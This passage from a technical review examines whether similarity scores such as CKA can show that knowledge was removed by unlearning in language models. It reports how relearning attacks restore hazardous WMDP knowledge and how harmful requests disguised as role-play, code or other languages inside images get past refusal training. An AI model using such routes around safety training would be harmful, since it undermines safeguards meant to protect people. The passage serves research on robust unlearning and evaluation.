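The neurons that dominated the similarity scores had little influence on the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these neurons to 0 in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Dividing each neuron's centered activations by their standard deviation made the similarities between words agree better with human judgements in almost every layer, so much of the information about word meaning was in neurons that had barely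 affected the original similarities. More recent work suggests that some outsized neurons are useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces those in the last layers of several modern models to a tendency to predict frequent words.

The pattern is even more extreme in larger models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found activations of about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. They occurred in only two neurons, on the first token of a text and on its first full stop or line break. Setting the four largest to 0 in one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 percent, but replacing them with their average values did not change accuracy. The model therefore needs these activations, but it uses them as constants that carry almost no information about the text.

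A constant can still create a lot of variance if it appears on only some tokens. The largest of these activations averages 2,557. If it occurs in one out of every hundred rows of the activation matrix, its variance is a²p(1 − p), or about 65,000. Ordinary activations in the same layer have standard deviations of around 0.5, so their variance is around 0.25. Rarity keeps a fact's variance small, but this activation is large enough to produce high variance even when it is rare.

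Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. Let c be the squared length of the first token's activation vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with it. The dominant direction then accounts for at least (c + α)/(c + 1) of the total squared activation. With c = 99, this is at least 99 percent. They observed the effect in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. When they removed the update that creates the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B, the activations did not become strongly concentrated in one direction.

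Their theorem concerns activations before centering. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the variance after centering in the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The largest principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of that variance.

The spectral formula for CKA shows what such a component does to the score. Let w be its share of the variance, and suppose that noise with the same variances replaces all the other components. The sum of the other components' squared variances cannot exceed the square of their total, so

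CKA ≥ w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The table applies this bound to some of the shares that Delisle and Tan report.

| Model (middle layer) | Share of variance in the largest component | Lowest possible CKA after noise replaces everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.999999 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.9990 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 0.9990 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.93 |
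| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.84 |

In GPT-2's middle layer, every direction but one could turn into noise and CKA would still be at least 0.999. Conversely, *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports that removing only the largest component lowered CKA to 0.27. By the spectral formula, a single layer with this score would have had about 93 percent of the sum of its squared variances in that component before the removal.

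Other scores based on variance have the same weakness. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the largest component unexplained.

How much one component dominates depends on the model and on which tokens a study includes. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds. Delisle and Tan found that one component explained 96.9 percent of the variance in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3 percent when they left out the first token of each text. The apparent conflict between the two papers may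 therefore come from using different tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7 percent even without the first token.

Recording only the last token of each text also avoids activations that occur only at the start, while averaging over all the tokens includes them. An activation of 2,557 on the first token adds 51 to the average for a 50-token text and 26 for a 100-token text, so the largest component could mostly reflect text length.

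Some researchers correct for outsized neurons before they compare activations. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares how models represent negation in four languages, sets the outsized neuron in Gemma models to 0 because that neuron would inflate the cosine similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. This gives every neuron the same variance, but it does not equalize the principal components, because many neurons that rise and fall together still form a principal component with high variance.

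### Measuring the variance of a particular fact

None of these results shows that a given fact, such as a person's birthplace, lies in a low-variance direction, or that unlearning would change that direction. Lampinen and colleagues studied features they had trained networks to report. The work on massive activations shows only that everything else shares the remaining variance, and some facts may still account for a large part of it.

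One can directly measure the share of variance that a known fact occupies by running the original model on inputs that involve the fact and similar inputs that do not, then calculating how much of the variation in a layer's activations this difference explains. The result applies only to that layer and those inputs. It may also be too low if the model encodes the fact in several ways, as the networks did with the hard feature.

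To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers also have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change. Lampinen and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that such experiments can test only directions they have already found, often with methods that favour high-variance directions.

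## High similarity after information or behaviour is lost

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity measures respond when a layer loses useful information. They recorded the activations of BERT's last layer, deleted principal components starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced activations and the full ones. They also trained a linear probe on the reduced activations to classify sentences by positive or negative sentiment. With all components included, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

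They counted a distance as large only if it exceeded the average distance between BERT models that differed only in the random seed, since any smaller distance could be harmless seed noise. Each measure had its own threshold.

| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passed the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% | 17% |
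| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% | 33% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 57% |

By the time CKA crossed its threshold, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The other two measures also crossed their thresholds late, but not as late as CKA.

The spectral formula explains the delay. When we delete components instead of replacing them with noise, the score against the full layer is

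CKA = √(Σ(kept) λᵢ² / Σ(all) λᵢ²)

CKA falls to 0.9 only once the deleted components account for 19 percent of the sum of the squared variances. A few large components usually account for most of that sum, so deleting the smallest components first hardly changes the score until very few remain.

This order of deletion is the least favourable one for CKA, and unlearning need not follow it. But the probe results show that the small components carried information about sentiment that the large ones did not. Ding and colleagues repeated the test on ten BERT models, with 14 stages of deletion in each of the last five layers. The rank correlation between distance and lost probe accuracy was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. A lower CKA score therefore tended to go with a larger loss of accuracy, but CKA tracked the loss less reliably than the other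 two measures.

In *Normalized Space Alignment*, Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) ran a similar test on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. On average across the first and last layers, CKA passed its threshold after 99 percent of the components were removed, compared with 96 percent for a measure based on topology and 90.25 percent for their own measure, which compares the distances between pairs of inputs. Their measure may have responded earlier partly because its threshold was easier to pass, since it also gave the smallest differences between random seeds. An image classifier may also have many small components that it doesn't need, so the percentages don't show how much useful information was lost. They do confirm that CKA's late response is not limited to BERT.

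### High scores for data and networks that never had the information

Cloos and colleagues instead started with random noise that contained no information about an experiment and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they trained decoders on the adjusted noise to measure how much information it contained about the monkeys' tasks.

In the colour-or-motion experiment described earlier, which used recordings from the frontal eye field, the noise lacked some of the task information even when its CKA score was close to 1. Unregularized linear regression had the same problem.

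The experiments also gave no general threshold for a sufficiently high score. Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which a decoder could recover 90 percent of the task information. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a similar task, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. For the angular Procrustes score, slightly more than 0.5 was enough in the prefrontal cortex, but more than 0.8 was needed in the frontal eye field. A threshold that works for one layer of a language model may therefore fail for another.

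When angular Procrustes similarity and CKA were optimized together on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. Reporting Procrustes distance would therefore add information that CKA leaves out.

These are brain recordings, and optimizing the score directly may produce unusual solutions. But the variances seem to matter more than the source of the data. Replacing the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances along their components gave good predictions of the score at which the noise would match each component.

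Networks can also have high CKA scores without having learned the same things. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three networks. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, another had memorized the same images with random labels, and the third was untrained, with random weights. CKA between the first network and each of the others was high in the early layers. Yet the filters in these layers looked completely different, and linear probes confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

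This is probably because early layers are still close to the input. Two images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so the input-to-input tables agree. A high CKA in these layers is therefore poor evidence of retained knowledge, because the untrained network had none. The problem is smaller in later layers, where training has more effect on which inputs resemble each other.

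Training can also raise CKA artificially. Davari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to keep giving the same answers while increasing the CKA between all its layers, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent. In the last hidden layer, the representations of many images from one class had moved far from the rest, which created one dominant direction. Layers that compute different things can therefore have high CKA if they share such a direction.

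### Erasing a concept with the smallest possible edit

In the deletion test, the probe still did better than chance when CKA passed its threshold. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. We can calculate its effect on CKA exactly.

A linear classifier for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a compound is toxic, outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its average output for a group of compounds therefore equals its output for the group's mean activation vector. If toxic and harmless compounds have the same mean vector, the classifier's average output is the same for both groups. Under any convex loss (a penalty whose average over several outputs is never lower than the penalty for their average), the classifier then does no better than a constant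 guess, even if its outputs vary within each group. If the means differ, some linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Removing all linearly readable information about the concept therefore means making the group means equal.

Many edits would do this. The one in *LEACE* rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction (whitening), removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction of the whitened activations (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

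Let z be the concept's label, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let c be the vector of covariances between z and each neuron. For two groups of equal size, c is half the difference between their means. The edit then simplifies to

x̃ = x − c · ẑ(x) / R²

where ẑ(x) is the best linear prediction of the label from the activations, and R² is the share of the label's variance that this prediction explains. Every input moves along c, by an amount proportional to its predicted label.

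Two quantities determine the effect on CKA. One is the variance that the edit removes, v = ‖c‖²/R². The other is s, the layer's variance along the direction of c before the edit. What remains after the edit is uncorrelated with what was removed, so the cross terms in CKA vanish and the score between the original and edited layers is

CKA = √(1 − v(2s − v) / Σλᵢ²)

In the earlier layer with neurons for sentence length, tone and toxicity, v and s are both 1 and the sum of the squared variances is 10,101. Erasing toxicity leaves CKA at 0.99995, even though in this layer the edit sets the toxicity neuron to 0 for every input, so no probe of any kind could recover the information.

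CKA can be just as insensitive on real layers. If the concept direction c is perpendicular to the component that holds 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, its share of the variance, s, cannot exceed the remaining 3 percent. Erasing the concept then leaves CKA at 0.9995 or higher, no matter how important the concept is to the model.

The result changes if the concept correlates with something that has high variance. Suppose toxic compounds appear in slightly longer sentences, so that toxicity and sentence length have a correlation of 0.1. The edit must now also remove the part of the length signal that predicts toxicity, which is 1 percent of that neuron's variance. CKA drops to 0.990, but almost all of this drop comes from the change to sentence length, so the score still provides little information about toxicity itself. A high CKA after an erasure is therefore often likely,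 but not certain.

*LEACE* shows that such an edit needs to remove few directions. Erasing 18 part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) from a BERT layer removed 17 independent directions. An older method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. In another test, the researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

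Losing so few directions can still have a large effect on a model. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how well the model predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The score rose from 0.69 to 1.73, almost halfway to the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The experiment did not measure CKA, which might well have fallen, because parts of speech vary in every sentence and could account for a lot of variance, and changes to early layers carry over into later ones. A single fact about one compound would probably account for much less variance.

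Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear probe may still find the concept, for example if one group's activations are more spread out than the other's. The paper conjectures that no method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even when the two groups have equal means, a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

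### Behaviour can change while activations stay similar

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained three such models to stop answering harmful requests, using only text examples. The training made the original harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, and kept the models' behaviour on ordinary questions close to the original. The researchers then presented harmful requests as writing inside images.

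For one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, unlearning reduced the share of responses without a refusal phrase from 85.6 to 0.9 percent. The share that LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, labelled unsafe fell from 33.8 to 0.4 percent. CKA between the original and unlearned models was still 0.95 on visual inputs. Balaji and colleagues used 100 inputs of each kind and a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. They concluded that unlearning had moved the boundary between answering and refusing without changing the representations of images much.

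Across the study's three models and two directions of transfer (from text to images and from images to text), lower CKA went with stronger transfer in five of the six cases. LLaVA was the exception, so applying the pattern from the other five cases would have led to the wrong conclusion about its behaviour.

These results don't show that LLaVA had lost the knowledge, since a model's behaviour can change without its knowledge being removed, and a further test gave evidence against removal. The researchers tried 90 more images in which harmful requests appeared as role-play, in other languages, in code or in similar disguises. This time 69.2 percent of the unlearned model's responses contained no refusal phrase, and LlamaGuard judged 16.3 percent unsafe. The 69.2 percent figure overestimates harmful answers because it includes nonsense and evasive replies. The 16.3 percent figure is probably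 too low, because when three people rated a sample of responses from the unlearned models, LlamaGuard had missed 74 percent of those they considered unsafe.

LLaVA probably still had the knowledge, as a reader might have concluded from the CKA of 0.95. But concluding that it would still answer the requests would have been wrong for the first set of images and partly right for the second. The score was the same in both situations, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

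The CKA score can also vary with the layer measured. A layer's activations depend only on the weights before it, so changes to later weights cannot affect its score. In all three models, CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. The language model's largest weight updates were in the last eight of its 32 layers. In Kaleem's models with frozen lower layers, CKA in those layers was exactly 1 because their weights could not change.

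The concept-erasing edit can produce the same situation. The edit is linear apart from a constant shift, so a developer can merge it into the weights that read from a layer instead of applying it to the layer's activations. A linear classifier then cannot detect the concept in what the next step of the network receives. The layer's activations do not change, so its CKA is 1.

The last hidden layer is not always the best place to look either. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time changed the model's predictions only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11. Previous work had found that linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. Information can thus be easiest to read in one layer but affect predictions most in another. Measuring CKA at a single layer could miss the change entirely, and averaging the score over all layers would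 dilute it.

### What a tighter threshold would gain

The best objection to the deletion test is that its threshold is too loose for unlearning. Ding and colleagues compared every distance with the distance between models trained from different random seeds, but an unlearned model starts from the original model's weights. If unlearning changed nothing, CKA would be 1, apart from rounding error. One could therefore treat any score below 0.999, or even 0.9999, as a sign of change, and CKA would then have detected the deletions in BERT much earlier.

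This is correct, and the gain can be calculated from the limit on CKA given earlier. Losing a component is certain to bring the score below a threshold t only if that component's variance is more than √(1 − t²) times √Σλᵢ².

| Threshold for CKA | Smallest lost component that brings CKA below the threshold (variance as a share of √Σλᵢ²) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% |
| 0.9999 | 1.4% |
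| 0.99999 | 0.45% |

Each additional nine in the threshold makes the smallest detectable component only about three times smaller. In GPT-2's middle layer, even a threshold of 0.9999 could miss the loss of a component with almost half of the variance that remains after excluding the largest component. A score above a tight threshold still rules out the complete loss of any component larger than the smallest detectable one, for that layer and those comparison inputs. The near-1 values that Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of recoverable knowledge provide at least this evidence.

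The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier all came from one pretrained model, and the similarity measures tracked their differences in accuracy even though the comparison inputs were ordinary sentences. CKA tracked these differences less well than the other measures, and the gap was statistically significant in most layers. When the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, no measure's correlation with accuracy on two other difficult tests exceeded 0.25. This fits the idea that a shared starting point makes the scores more informative, although accuracy also varied less in those tests.

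A shared starting point removes the noise from random seeds, but not the changes from further training. Most unlearning methods also train on the retain set, or on a loss term that keeps the model's other answers stable, and every update can stretch or rotate directions unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. A threshold tight enough to catch the loss of toxicity would therefore also flag the harmless stretch of the length neuron described earlier.

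One way to choose a threshold is to fine-tune copies of the original model on retain data alone, with the same number of steps and learning rate as in unlearning, and record their CKA with the original. If these copies score between 0.9990 and 0.9995, an unlearned model with a score of 0.9992 shows no more change than ordinary training causes. It could still have lost a component too small to stand out from that variation. A score of 0.99 would show that unlearning changed the layer more than ordinary training did, but not whether the change affected toxicity or sentence length.

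## Low similarity while knowledge survives

A fall in CKA shows that a layer now arranges the comparison inputs differently, but the layer may still hold all the same information in a form that a later layer can use. The simplest such rearrangement moves one group of inputs away from the rest, and Davari and colleagues calculated how far this can lower the score.

### Moving one group of inputs

Suppose the comparison inputs are 500 sentences from a forget set and 500 from a retain set. We add the same vector, c·v, to a layer's centered activations for every forget-set sentence, where v is a unit vector and c is the distance moved. The retain-set activations stay the same, and the distances within each group do not change.

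CKA centers the new activations before comparing them. If a share ρ of the inputs stayed still, the overall mean has moved by (1 − ρ)c along v. After centering, the unmoved inputs therefore sit (1 − ρ)c behind their old positions and the moved inputs sit ρc ahead of theirs. Every cell of the input-to-input table gains a term that grows with c²:

| Pair of inputs | Term that grows with c² |
|---|---|
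| Both unmoved | (1 − ρ)²c² |
| Both moved | ρ²c² |
| One of each | −ρ(1 − ρ)c² |

When c is large, these terms are much larger than all the others, and the table approaches the rank-one form ggᵀ, where g has one value for all unmoved inputs and another for all moved ones. Such a table contains little beyond which group each input belongs to.

Davari and colleagues proved that as c grows, CKA between the original and the moved activations tends to

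[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √PR

- ρ is the share of inputs that did not move.
- m is the mean of the unmoved group's original activations, so ‖m‖² measures how far that group already was from the overall average.
- E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the original activation vectors. Because they are centered, it equals the total variance.
- PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many components share the variance. It is 1 if a single component holds all of it, and equals the number of neurons if every component has the same variance.

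The limit is the same whichever group moves. After centering, the two group means, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so the other group's mean is −ρm/(1 − ρ). If we substitute this for m and swap ρ with 1 − ρ, the factors cancel and the limit is unchanged. More directly, moving the forget set forward by c gives the same arrangement as moving the retain set back by c, apart from a shift of all the inputs together, which centering removes.

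If ρ is 0.5, ‖m‖² is 0.05 times the mean squared length, and the participation ratio is 16, the limit is 1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

We can also work out the score on the way there. Let B be the variance between the two groups, which equals ρ‖m‖²/(1 − ρ), and let Q be √Σλᵢ². If the original activations do not vary along v, the move creates a new direction with variance w = ρ(1 − ρ)c², and

CKA = (Q² + wB) / (Q · √(Q² + 2wB + w²))

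This tends to B/Q, which is the theorem's limit in shorter form. In the example, most of the drop comes early:

| Distance moved, relative to the typical length of an activation vector | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 0.20 |

If v is perpendicular to a linear classifier's weights, the move changes none of the classifier's outputs. Davari and colleagues show that if a linear classifier separates the two groups before the move, one can choose v so that it still separates them afterwards, with the same boundary and margin. In the example, CKA could be 0.2 while one classifier works equally well on both versions of the layer. A later layer with no weight on v would also be unaffected by the move.

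A large shift is rarely this harmless in a real transformer. Most transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard size before the next step uses it, so a shift ten times the vector's length shrinks everything else about tenfold. The model's answers may well change as a result. But this would suppress the information rather than remove it, because a readout with larger weights can still recover it from the layer.

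The limit can also be close to 1. This happens when the difference between the two groups already accounted for nearly all the layer's variance, so moving them further apart hardly changes the table. Davari and colleagues expect low values in practice partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. This argument is weak because the formula divides one squared length by another, so shrinking all activations leaves the ratio unchanged. The limit is small when the groups' means are close together compared with the spread within each group, which is likely when the forget and retain sets cover similar material.

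### Centering and the choice of inputs

The same edit gives a CKA of exactly 1 on the 500 forget-set sentences alone, because it shifts all their representations by the same vector, which centering subtracts. The retain-set sentences alone also score exactly 1, because their representations do not move. The score is near 0.2 only when CKA is computed on both sets together.

Two researchers could therefore report different CKA scores for the same unlearned model, one 1 and the other 0.2, and both be correct. A CKA score is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the comparison inputs came from the forget set, the retain set or both.

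Centering each group separately before computing CKA on the mixed set would remove the effect of the shift, but it would also remove any information contained in the difference between the groups, such as whether a text is about the forgotten topic. A model that had lost this distinction would then score the same as one that had kept it.

### Experiments with changes that keep information

Davari and colleagues first tested their theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from an identical cube next to it, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The arrangement of the points within each cube stayed the same, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. By the formula above, a distance of about 11 is enough to cause this drop, which is less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube.

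CKA with an RBF kernel fell too, unless the bandwidth was very small (0.2 times the median distance). In 1,000 dimensions almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart, so a kernel this narrow treats each point as similar only to itself. The table of pairwise similarities then looks much the same for any data of this kind. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that two representations match, and it is no reason to prefer a small bandwidth.

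The second test used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images, then shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with more than 90 percent accuracy.

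Moving a single image was enough to produce a low score, though the image had to move much further. The theorem also covers this case. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 16 and one moved input of typical length, CKA approaches about 0.0004 as that input moves further away. But the input has to move about 50 times the typical length before CKA drops to 0.7.

Distances this large occur in language models. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear on only a few tokens and are roughly 80 times as long as an ordinary activation vector in the same layer. If unlearning changed which tokens have them, CKA computed over tokens could fall sharply whether or not the model had lost any facts.

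In these experiments the researchers moved the activations by hand, and they acknowledge that many applications may never produce such changes. But a similar shift appeared in the network described earlier, which they had trained to raise the CKA between its layers, not to produce that shift.

That experiment was one of a series on CKA maps, which show the score between every pair of layers in a network. When Davari and colleagues instead trained the same network for the lowest possible CKA between all layers, its accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.4 percent. On corrupted images that the network had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 66.0 to 65.5 percent. The researchers also drew maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow and a sword. The trained networks reproduced these maps closely, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 percent.

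Further training can also give a wide network the similarity map of a thin one. Earlier studies had treated the distinctive block pattern in the maps of wide networks as evidence about how such networks work. Three wide versions of the image classifier ResNet-34 ended up with maps almost identical to the thin version's, and their accuracies were between 93.2 and 94.1 percent.

Not every network kept its accuracy when trained for low CKA. A vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, fell from 88.7 to 85.2 percent when the researchers minimized the CKA between its layers. The maps also compare layers within one network, not the same layer before and after a change, and ordinary unlearning does not train a network to produce a particular map. But they show how much the similarity between a network's layers can change while its answers stay nearly the same.

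*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that pairs of networks can compute exactly the same function while their CKA tends to 0. Duplicating neurons can change the score without changing the function. For example, a network's output might be a weighted sum of two uncorrelated hidden neurons, each with a variance of 1. In one copy of the network, the first neuron is replaced by 100 identical neurons, each with a hundredth of the original output weight. In another copy, the second neuron is replaced in the same way. Both copies give the same output for every input, but the components have variances of 100 and 1 in the first copy and 1 and 100 in the second, so their CKA is 200 / 10,001, or about 0.02. The paper also shows that CKA returns to 1 once both networks are converted to a standard form that removes this freedom to scale and duplicate neurons.

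Davari and colleagues saw a similar drop in CKA, to 0, when they multiplied artificial activations by random invertible matrices, even though another linear step can completely undo such a multiplication.

A low score can also reflect real differences. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of models to learn different features by pushing down the CKA between them. This worked with image classifiers, and the combined models gave better features for unfamiliar images than ordinary models trained separately and then combined. With language models, no version of the method beat the ordinary combination at predicting unfamiliar text.

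### Displacement in unlearned models

Some unlearning methods are designed to move a model's activations on the forget set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model with one loss term that pushes these activations towards a random vector and another that keeps retain-set activations close to the original model's. This resembles the theorem's set-up, with the forget set as the group that moves.

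CKA on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set inputs should then fall a long way. The score on the forget set alone is harder to predict. If every activation moved the same fraction of the way towards the target, the differences between them would all shrink by the same factor. CKA ignores overall scale, so it would stay at 1. Real training is less uniform, so the score will depend on how unevenly the activations moved.

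*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, found that much of this displacement was superficial and that part of the supposedly unlearned knowledge was still in the model. A low CKA after RMU is therefore expected, given the method's training goal, and cannot show how much knowledge remains.

### Changes that relearning reverses

Methods that do not aim for a fixed target can also change activations a lot without removing much knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined which principal components unlearning changes and which of those changes last.

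They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, on every token of the forget set and computed the principal components of each layer. They then measured how far the activations moved along each component vₖ during unlearning, and how much of that movement a relearning test reversed. With h₀ for the original model's activations, hᵤ for the unlearned model's and hᵣ for the activations after relearning, the two measures are

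Change ratioₖ = |(hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − h₀)·vⱼ|

Recovery ratioₖ = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ

The change ratio is a component's share of the total movement. The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning moves the activations all the way back along that component and 0 if it leaves them where unlearning put them.

A few dominant components held most of the variance, and most of the change during unlearning was along them. The many minor components, each with little variance, changed little. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change in the dominant components, but a much smaller share of the change in the minor ones.

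This pattern appeared with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and with five other methods or combinations of methods, including RMU. It also held when Xiao and colleagues used only a quarter of the forget set and when they updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

#### Why dominant components change and recover most

The explanation in the paper starts from a simplified model of training, in which small changes to the weights have a linear effect on the activations. Let σₖ² be the variance of component k. Under this approximation, the average squared movement along a component during unlearning is proportional to σₖ², apart from a small noise term. Relearning follows

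Recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant (unrelated to the distance in the translation theorem). When a dominant component has recovered by 95 percent, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 3 percent.

More steps would eventually close this gap, so Xiao and colleagues add a second argument. They suggest that dominant components encode features that many texts on a topic share, so each relearning example pushes the model in the same direction. Minor components encode details of individual examples, so the pushes from different examples largely cancel. Training on related texts also cannot restore the details of texts missing from the relearning data.

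The theory fits the measurements but relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that a change to the weights affects all directions in activation space about equally, and that RMU's target vector acts as a small source of noise. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with RMU's method, which pushes activations far from their original values.

The claim that minor components barely change also depends on measuring change in absolute distances, as the change ratio does. If the squared movement is proportional to σₖ², the movement itself is proportional to the component's standard deviation. Relative to its normal range, a minor component would then change as much as a dominant one. A small change ratio therefore doesn't prove that the information in the minor components was undisturbed. The relearning results are better evidence on that point.

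#### Testing the explanation

If changes to minor components are harder to reverse, a method that targets them should withstand relearning better. Xiao and colleagues built one called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU removes the mean direction and the largest components from the activations, so that training acts mainly on the minor components.

They tested it on three forget sets. WMDP-Cyber has 203 multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity, and WMDP-Bio has 144 about hazardous biology. Both also include short factual sentences for each question. Years lists twentieth-century events and their dates. They unlearned each whole set, retrained the model on 80 percent of it, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. They chose the split so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. A rise in accuracy is therefore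 unlikely to come from answers in the retraining data, as it could have in the Yi-6B relearning result described earlier.

The table gives accuracy after relearning, with the rise since unlearning in brackets. Accuracy is the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and guessing yields about 25 percent. MLP Breaking makes activations perpendicular to their original values, and CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates.

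| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 (+26.0) | 49.8 (+23.1) | 64.3 (+31.4) |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 (+25.1) | 48.7 (+20.7) | 54.9 (+24.1) |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 (+28.4) | 58.8 (+28.9) | 51.5 (+24.5) |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 (+26.0) | 57.5 (+28.5) | 49.5 (+20.6) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 (+17.0) | 29.7 (+7.6) | 39.4 (+6.7) |
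| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 (+5.7) | 26.4 (+3.6) | 30.9 (+5.0) |

RMU and MLP Breaking lowered accuracy to between 27 and 33 percent, but relearning restored much of the lost accuracy. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy returned to within three points of the original model's. MCU alone reduced the rise in accuracy from relearning only a little. Combined with CIR, it reduced the rise to between 3.6 and 5.7 points. The combination also gave a smaller rise than CIR alone on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, for all three forget sets.

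Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions the method leaves out. They removed the same number each time, but chose the largest components, medium-sized ones or random ones. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 percent with the largest components removed, 36.9 percent with the medium-sized ones and 37.6 percent with random ones. On WMDP-Bio, the figures were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7 percent. Removing medium-sized or random directions was hardly better than removing none, which supports the idea that the method should avoid the dominant components.

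The rises in accuracy on WMDP-Cyber (5.7, 17.4 and 17.7 points) make the difference look larger than it is. The two weaker versions started at about 20 percent, which is below chance, so part of their rise was only a return to chance.

There is also evidence that the minor components do not fully explain MCU's resistance to relearning. Sharpness-aware minimization makes trained weights less sensitive to small changes, but it does not single out minor components. Combining it with MLP Breaking and CIR kept accuracy after relearning on WMDP-Cyber to 28.5 percent, which is better than the 31.6 percent for MCU. MCU did better on the other two forget sets.

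The mean direction mattered a great deal on WMDP-Bio. When MCU removed the largest components but not the mean direction, accuracy after relearning was 35.4 percent, worse than without MCU. Changes along the mean direction thus seem especially easy to reverse. If unlearning shifts all forget-set activations equally along this direction, the shift does not affect CKA computed on the forget set alone, because CKA subtracts the mean activation.

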